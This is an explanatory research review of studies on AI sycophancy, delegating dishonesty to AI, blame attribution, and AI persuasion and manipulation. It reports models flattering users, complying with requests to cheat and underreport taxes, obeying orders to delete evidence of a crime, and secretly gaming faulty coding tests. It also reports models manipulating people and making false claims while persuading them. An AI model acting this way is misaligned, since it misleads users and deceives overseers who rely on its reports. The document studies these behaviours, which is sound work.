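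Someone who asks a chatbot "Why is my sister being so unreasonable?" is searching in a similar way, because the question assumes that she is. A search engine might return some pages that disagree. A chatbot composes its answer for this user, and it may be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or affirm its user more than the facts or ordinary human judgement support. *Pander Score* (2026) gives a narrower definition for factual questions, in which a model panders when its support for a claim follows the user's apparent opinion more closely than the user's evidence warrants.

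Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, wrote two opening messages to a chatbot for each of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. The two messages differed only in which way the user was leaning. The chatbot's first reply was 23 percentage points more likely to include a given argument if that argument supported the user's leaning.

### Cheng and colleagues on personal conflicts

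The best-known study of how sycophancy affects people is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages: everyday requests for advice, Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a signature. They counted how often each model explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

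Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the figures for the three sets (48, 51 and 47) average about 49, and a relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. On the everyday questions, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%.

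The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

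After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These are differences of about one point and half a point, respectively, on seven-point scales. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

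Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People thought less of the replies labelled as AI, but sycophancy influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much whichever label they saw. The label did affect Glickman and Sharot's participants, perhaps because they saw only a bare answer and had to judge how much the adviser knew. A reply about a conflict includes reasons, which people can find convincing whoever wrote them.

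The interactions were all brief, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* points out. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions and did not follow up to see whether they made peace. Their closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

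### Which people should AI be compared with?

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 comment in *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted the experimental findings but questioned the human baseline, because highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too. According to Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng also warned that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic.

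Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the AI's role. They had used people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because many users see AI as a neutral outsider. They added that their findings held with judgements from paid online workers instead of Reddit readers. They left open whether friends of the person asking would agree more or less than strangers do.

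The reply is reasonable for users who want a neutral opinion. A friend may be expected to take your side after a quarrel, but people who mistake the same response for an impartial judgment will be misled by it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective.

### Does sycophantic advice push people further apart?

The experiments on conflicts compared replies that affirmed people with replies that criticised them, and had no neutral condition. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from affirmation making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. We also can't tell how either group would have felt without talking to an AI.

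Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without AI. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, most for real money, and said beforehand which way they were leaning. Before each final choice, they had no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. If sycophancy drives people towards extremes, those with opposite leanings should end up further apart after a chat.

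The ordinary chatbot brought the two sides closer together. Without AI, the gap between them was about one standard deviation, the typical spread of people's choices. The chatbot reduced it by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62% of its arguments supported the user's side. The other 38% apparently contained points that users had not considered. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% of them predicted that the gap would grow.

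With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. More sycophancy therefore pulled people towards their own side, as Cheng and colleagues found, but in these tasks it only cancelled out the benefit of the advice. Deciding how much to save also differs from deciding whether to apologise, because people have more reason to protect their self-image in a quarrel, and a chatbot that is told only one side has fewer facts to correct them with. Nobody has yet compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot for people's own conflicts.

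### Why training on approval can sustain the problem

Developers often train chatbots on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If people choose agreeable answers slightly more often than those answers deserve, the model will learn to agree. This bias would be hard to remove by recruiting more careful raters, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study sincerely thought the sycophantic replies were better. A company that judges its models by ratings or return visits also has an incentive to make them agreeable.

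In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to the news report *Openai chatgpt gpt 4o update sycophantic*.

However, preference training may not be where sycophancy begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as they were at the end of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the sycophancy seems to come from earlier stages, in which models learn from ordinary text and from example answers that developers select. A commercial chatbot that learns from the reactions of millions of users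 might differ from these models. Still, the finding suggests that changing how raters give feedback would not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results if people prefer affirmation to criticism but dislike more flattery than the ordinary chatbot already gives.

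### Are newer models less sycophantic?

Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

Anthropic studied conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic then used training data on relationship guidance for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that it was sycophantic half as often on that subject as its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

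These results are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's classifier looked for signs such as excessive praise and backing down when a user objects. A model could improve on both and still offer more arguments for whatever the user is inclined to do. Specific training can apparently reduce some kinds of sycophancy, but models in general still tend to side with their users.

### Borrowed confidence

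Shaw and Nave's participants were more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people also pick up confidence from an AI's statements of how sure it is. They asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and rated their confidence each time.

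The AI answered 80% of its questions correctly and gave an average confidence of 80.4%, so its confidence matched its accuracy. The participants were right only about 64% of the time on their own. In the middle stage, they rated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's answer to that question. Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was removed, but their accuracy did not change.

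Most participants were already overconfident, but less confident than the AI. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and 72% confident on average, and working with the AI raises their confidence to 76%. Their overconfidence has grown from 8 percentage points to 12, even though the AI's stated confidence matched its own accuracy. A few participants started out more confident than the AI, and moving closer to its confidence level helped them.

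When participants first worked alone, the more confident ones tended to be slightly more accurate. This link disappeared after they worked with the AI, which matters for any team that lets its more confident member decide. Confidence picked up from the AI can also make people rely on it too little. Among participants who received the AI's predictions as advice, those with poorly calibrated confidence were more likely to reject its correct answers, probably because most of them were too sure of their own.

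Telling people immediately whether each answer was right weakened the effect, and the change in the final stage was no longer significant. Because every participant worked with the AI in the middle stage, some of the rise in confidence may have come from practice. The experiment also tested only AI confidence given as a percentage, whereas chatbots more often convey it through wording and tone.

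## Do people behave less honestly when an AI acts for them?

So far, this report has discussed people who use AI to reach their own judgements. People can also delegate, which means handing a task to another agent, human or machine, to do on their behalf. Delegation creates a different risk, because people may let an agent do something they would be ashamed to do themselves.

People lie much less than economists long assumed when lying pays and nobody can catch them. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experiments in which more than 44,000 people could lie for money without being caught. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of a dollar, honest reports would earn about 50 cents on average, and people took home 62.

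The researchers then ran new experiments to find out why. Only two of the explanations they considered fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. Put simply, a person lies if

extra money > cost of being dishonest + cost of seeming dishonest

People don't want to seem dishonest, so they are more likely to lie when the lie looks less suspicious. In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the high-paying result. When the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, a high report became easier to believe, and the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points as a result.

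Giving an agent a vague instruction could make it easier to benefit from dishonesty without appearing or feeling dishonest. A client who tells an accountant to "get my tax bill as low as you can" may end up with the same false return as one who tells the accountant to leave out half their income. But the client who gave the vague instruction can deny having wanted a false return, to other people and perhaps to themselves. Researchers call this plausible deniability.

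### The die-roll game

Researchers often measure dishonesty with a die-rolling game. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and some numbers pay more than others. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with the results expected by chance. If a six pays best, about 100 of 600 honest people should report a six. If 250 do, then about 150 (30%) of the 500 who rolled another number lied to get the highest payment.

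In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a version of the die-roll task in which a computer showed each participant ten rolls, so the researchers could compare every report with the true number. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60, a gain of 25 cents at most from cheating. Abeler and colleagues found that people lie less when researchers can see the true result, so this version probably makes people look more honest than a private roll would.

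Some evidence suggests that behaviour in such games reflects conduct elsewhere. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, tested passengers on public transport and found that dishonesty in laboratory tasks correlated with dishonesty in the field. But fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the tasks than other fare dodgers, so temporary circumstances also affect behaviour in the tasks. Other researchers have linked behaviour in the game to misconduct at school and to deceptive selling.

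These correlations make the game useful for comparing groups, but not for predicting how many people will cheat on their taxes. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The truth about lies*, also found substantial publication bias in research on dishonesty, meaning that some results are more likely to be published than others. This is less of a concern for the results of Köbis and colleagues, because they preregistered all their studies with human participants.

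### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments in four main studies. In Study 1, they randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Some of those who used the program wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 1, report 1". Others chose whether to train it on example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In Study 2, 801 people did the same task, but those offered the program could choose to report for themselves instead. The table leaves out those who did so.

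| How people reported in Köbis and colleagues' studies | What counted as honest | Honest, both studies | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Every report matched the roll | about 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Through written rules | Every rule matched the roll | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Through training data | They chose the honest examples | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
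| Through a dial | They chose "maximize accuracy" | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The presence of a machine can't explain most of this drop, because honesty ranged from 75% to 15% across the three groups that used one. To cheat with rules, people had to write down that a one should be reported as a six, which is hard to explain away. People who used the dial could earn the same money without ever mentioning a false report.

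Even so, people who wrote rules were about 20 points less honest than people who reported for themselves, a result the researchers had not expected. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares this to shoplifting, saying that taking an item yourself feels different from sending a drone into the shop to get it.

Köbis and colleagues also expected more people in Study 2 to delegate when the interface was vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they were offered. Many people cheated once they were using a vague interface, but they apparently didn't seek one out in order to cheat.

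### How much is due to the dial itself?

The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. If everyone had set the dial at random, 86% would have counted as cheats, close to what the researchers found. But the choices do not look random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release on the research, between a third and a half cheated as much as they could. Even if that means a third of the cheats rather than of everyone, it is about 28% of the group, twice what chance would produce. The people who chose a middle position are harder to judge. Some may have wanted a little extra money, while others may have thought the middle was a reasonable compromise without considering what the program would report.

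The dial also presented profit as an option. Participants may have assumed that researchers who offer a setting called "maximize profit" don't mind if people use it. The training data had the same problem, since the researchers supplied the dishonest examples. People who reported for themselves or wrote rules had to choose each false number themselves. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of vagueness from the effect of suggestion. New labels for the dial gave similar results, but those labels also named profit. A better test would use a dial that runs from "report the true numbers" to "report higher numbers than the true ones". If people were more honest with that dial, deniability would be the likelier explanation.

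The researchers tried to measure moral cost directly by asking participants about feelings such as guilt at the end of each study, but they found no clear pattern. The idea that vague instructions make cheating feel less bad is therefore an inference from what people did.

However, the dial resembles some real products. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing software, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to move so that an artificial shortage would push up fares. A company that sets a profit target may get this result whether its managers are using the software to avoid blame or simply choosing from the options it offers.

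### People and language models as agents

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would a person. In Study 3, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot, and then to say which numbers they had wanted each to report. Judged by those answers, about 25% of the instructions were dishonest, and people did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

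A written instruction can be as vague as a dial setting. Scientific American quotes one participant who told the agent to do what it thought right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Yet the share of dishonest instructions was close to the share among people who wrote rules, and far below the share among people who used the dial. This counts against the view that people cheat whenever they can be vague, and fits the idea that the dial's labels partly explain the cheating among people who used it. Some cheating may have gone uncounted, because outside raters classed 40% of the same written instructions as dishonest.

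The human and AI agents differed much more. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn five cents for each report that matched what the writer had wanted. When the writer wanted the maximum payout regardless of the rolls, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck press release. Many of the people who refused reported the true numbers and gave up their own bonus. The gap remained when the researchers secretly swapped the instructions written for people and for the chatbot, so differences in wording did not cause it.

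In another test with 55 requests for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98% of the time.

A person who lies for a stranger bears the moral burden while the stranger gets most of the money. A model has no such burden, so whether it complies depends on its training and its instructions. This difference in compliance matters even if people never ask machines for more cheating than they ask of each other. About 15 of every 100 instructions in Study 3 asked for full cheating. At the human rate, agents would carry out about 6 of the 15, and at GPT-4's rate they would carry out 14. The total amount of cheating would grow further if people delegated more tasks because machines made delegation cheap.

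### A lie with a victim

Nobody obvious loses when someone inflates a die roll, since the money comes from the researchers. Study 4 replaced the game with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, and then an agent declared their income. The researchers took 35% of whatever the agent declared and gave it to the Red Cross, a charity most participants said they supported. A participant therefore received

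pay = income earned − 0.35 × income declared

which is highest when the agent declares nothing. One participant wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income."

People wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average and machines to declare 82.9%. This difference was small but, unlike the one in the die-roll game, statistically significant. When the writer wanted to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%.

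Köbis and colleagues report that GPT-4 declared all of the income in 35% of these cases, as often as people did. On this task, people were therefore no more likely than the model to refuse outright, but they compromised more often, declaring part of the income in 39% of cases compared with 4% for GPT-4.

The tax game also helps answer the objection that the stakes were tiny. Abeler and colleagues found that people were about as reluctant to lie when the payoff was 500 times larger, and behaved much the same when another participant bore the loss. But those people reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues did not test the dial or the training data in the tax game, so the largest drops in honesty come only from a game with no visible victim and 25 cents at stake. Fear of punishment, which restrains many people in real life, was also largely absent.

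### Telling models not to cheat

The researchers tested three warnings, or guardrails, meant to stop models from complying. A general one said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific one said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a prohibitive one forbade misreporting under any circumstances. They put each one either in the system prompt, where a provider gives standing instructions that users don't see, or at the end of the user's message.

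In the die-roll game, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the six combinations. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibitive message came at the end of the user's request. That position also worked best in the tax game, where even the milder messages placed there were usually enough to stop every model except Llama 3.3 from cheating.

The most effective guardrail, a ban in the user's request that names the specific kind of cheating, is hard to use in practice. Someone who wants to cheat will not add one. A provider could add it automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of dishonesty. General reminders are easier to deploy but worked less well.

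### What about newer models?

Köbis and colleagues tested models that companies have since replaced, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiments with current ones. The nearest test is *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), which placed 16 models in a fictional company where the chief executive told them to delete evidence of a serious crime. Twelve of the models obeyed at least half the time, and four never did. One of those four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had almost always cheated at dice when asked. Whether a model will lie about a few cents is therefore a poor guide to what it will do in a grave case. Rivasseau ran only one scenario, ten times per model, so the rates are rough.

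Newer models also differ widely in how often they cheat without being asked. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks in which a faulty test made honest success impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. Across the three models that cheated, only 27% of the dishonest attempts came with a clear explanation of the problem. A user who only wants the tests to pass could benefit from such cheating and truthfully say that they never requested it or knew about it.

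### Who gets the blame?

Deniability is more useful if other people accept it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people assign blame, from 0 to 100, in stories where an AI hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 and the AI 47.4. When the user had only told the AI to make money, they gave the user 49.7 and the AI 73.7. The vague goal reduced the user's blame by 37 points, which is partly fair because that user had no reason to expect a crime. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge someone who was vague on purpose.

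In other situations, involving an AI gives people no such protection. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly, but did not say which member was at fault. In all four of their studies, participants rated the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined being that human. None of the studies was preregistered.

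These results are compatible if people blame whoever seems to have been free to choose. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew that the AI itself had picked the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had no such information, and they tended to see the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. A vague instruction may therefore protect a user from blame only when others can see that the AI chose the method. Written prompts could help or hurt the user, because they record exactly what the user asked for.

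Selfish advice from an AI does not seem to excuse a selfish decision any more than the same advice from a person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants punished selfish decisions equally whether an AI or a person had advised the decision-maker. They held human advisers more responsible than AI advisers, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

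Under American law, an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI itself. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear any, and the jurors had to divide the fault again among the user, the company that deployed the system and the victim. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company in between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

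## How far can conversation with an AI change beliefs and public actions?

In persuasion, an AI talks to people to change what they believe or do, whereas in delegation people tell the AI what to do. A campaign might use a chatbot to win votes, and a charity might use one to raise money. Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, a persuasive one argues for a position chosen by someone other than the user.

### Persuasion and manipulation

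*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement, describes two AI models that give health advice. One provides facts that help you make a well-informed decision, while the other uses fear to pressure you into a harmful one.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. It distinguishes rational persuaders, who are open about their aims, offer relevant facts and sound reasons, and leave the other person free to weigh them, from manipulators, who bypass the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

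This definition depends on the method, not the result. A relative who frightens someone into a check-up may be manipulating them even if the check-up saves their life, while a doctor who honestly recommends a treatment that goes badly is not. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate process harm, which occurs whenever someone tries to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person then believes or does something against their own interests. They note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where significant harm results or is likely.

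### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments in the UK, they collected 76,977 responses and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that had instructions to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned some people to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect is

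effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

The comparison with a control group matters because people may answer differently the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them. If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 points, not 10.

These effects are average changes in points on the agreement scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. An effect of 10 could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

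A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues changed one feature of the models at a time. The table gives average gains, in points on the agreement scale.

| Change tested by Hackenburg and colleagues | Effect without it | Gain |
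|---|---|---|
| Training two open models to pick persuasive replies | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Prompting raised persuasiveness by up to 27% in relative terms, and further training raised it by up to 51%. The most successful kind of training used a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This method made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

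Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among the companies' own models. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive, although many people fear it more than anything else about AI in politics. The models had access to participants' initial opinions and, in some tests, their age, gender and party. The same facts seem to have worked on most participants, so there was less to gain from tailoring arguments to each person.

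The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Telling the model to appeal to a person's moral values worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have aided persuasion, since another model made more of them when told to use fabricated information but was no more persuasive.

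Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of features would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, which makes it hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 20 facts seems to be responding to reasons, but if six of the facts are false, they have also been misled. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, so a model that makes mistakes because it has to produce so many claims may not qualify, even though it still misleads the listener.

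### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five groups of human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten policy issues by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models moved attitudes by about 13 points.

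| Human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost.

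The AI's lead came mainly from its speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI argues better than people, sentence for sentence. The gap might be smaller in speech, since people talk much faster than they type.

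### Does a change of attitude lead to action?

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, which takes more effort than moving a slider on a survey. The study asked UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants first talked to an AI about the petition or, in the control group, about a neutral topic such as recycling. They could then sign on a separate website by entering their name and email address, and only those who finished the process counted as having signed.

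In the first study, with 8,000 people, the conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. In the second study, with 9,950 responses, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 points. The studies used different models, instructions and petitions, so the larger effect in the second doesn't show that newer models are more persuasive.

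The control group never discussed the petition, so the results include any effect of hearing about a cause and being asked to help. A leaflet or a volunteer might also have had that effect.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not also produce the most signatures. In the first study, the correlation between the two effects across 15 combinations of model and instructions was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second study, it was 0.18 across eight strategies.

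These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so people's attitudes may still be related to whether they sign. They are also imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. But other results also suggest that a strategy's effect on attitudes is a poor guide to its effect on signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others.

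One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. Supporters had little room to become more favourable but may have needed prompting to act. An experiment that measures only attitudes would miss this influence on action.

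Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders included a test with real money. Participants talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in the control group, to an AI about something non-political. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

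The AI's lead of 14.7 pence over the canvassers is well established, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The claim that it was "more than 3x" as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, whereas canvassers often work face to face.

### Why did more manipulation not bring more success?

None of these experiments separated manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

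Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as making a risky investment fund look attractive. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people and not to deceive the other half. Afterwards participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition, investing a bonus or giving up part of it for a trial of a supplement. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictional.

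The researchers used another model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign petitions, and both did better than the cards.

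The results were mixed on the other topics. When instructed to manipulate, the model was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their preferences between supplements. Most other measures showed no significant difference.

The number of attempts was a poor guide to success, possibly in part because a simple count treats all tactics alike, while some may backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to do so when it disparaged other people or groups. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

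The model could also use ordinary arguments in both conditions. If facts account for most of the persuasion, as the experiments on political attitudes suggest, adding more manipulative tactics may make little difference. The researchers counted every change of mind as a success, whether it came from a good reason or a trick.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A model may appeal to fear because a person is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective. The study randomised the overall instructions but not the individual tactics, so it can't rule this out.

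Developers can therefore find process harm by counting manipulative phrases in transcripts, but the count can't show how much influence a model has. They also can't assume that influence measured in one country will be the same in another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to act in line with the model's goal, even though their beliefs strengthened less.

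The comparison with cards may also exaggerate the danger of AI manipulation, because conversation tends to persuade people more than static text does. King adds that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour in the real world.

### What happens when nobody pays people to listen?

Participants in these experiments were paid, which gave the AI an attentive audience. In the 2025 experiments, people could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they averaged seven, so some evidently found the conversations interesting. They had already signed up for a study, though, and many other people would never start such a conversation.

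Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose AI assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some people had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally, while others had an unmodified one. At the end, some of those with the unmodified assistant had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

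The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the hidden persuasion and about 21 with the open conversation.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the assistant, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

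Rarity can't explain the whole gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

which is about five times what the researchers found. The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words that named the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. And the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the effect of an earlier remark had time to fade.

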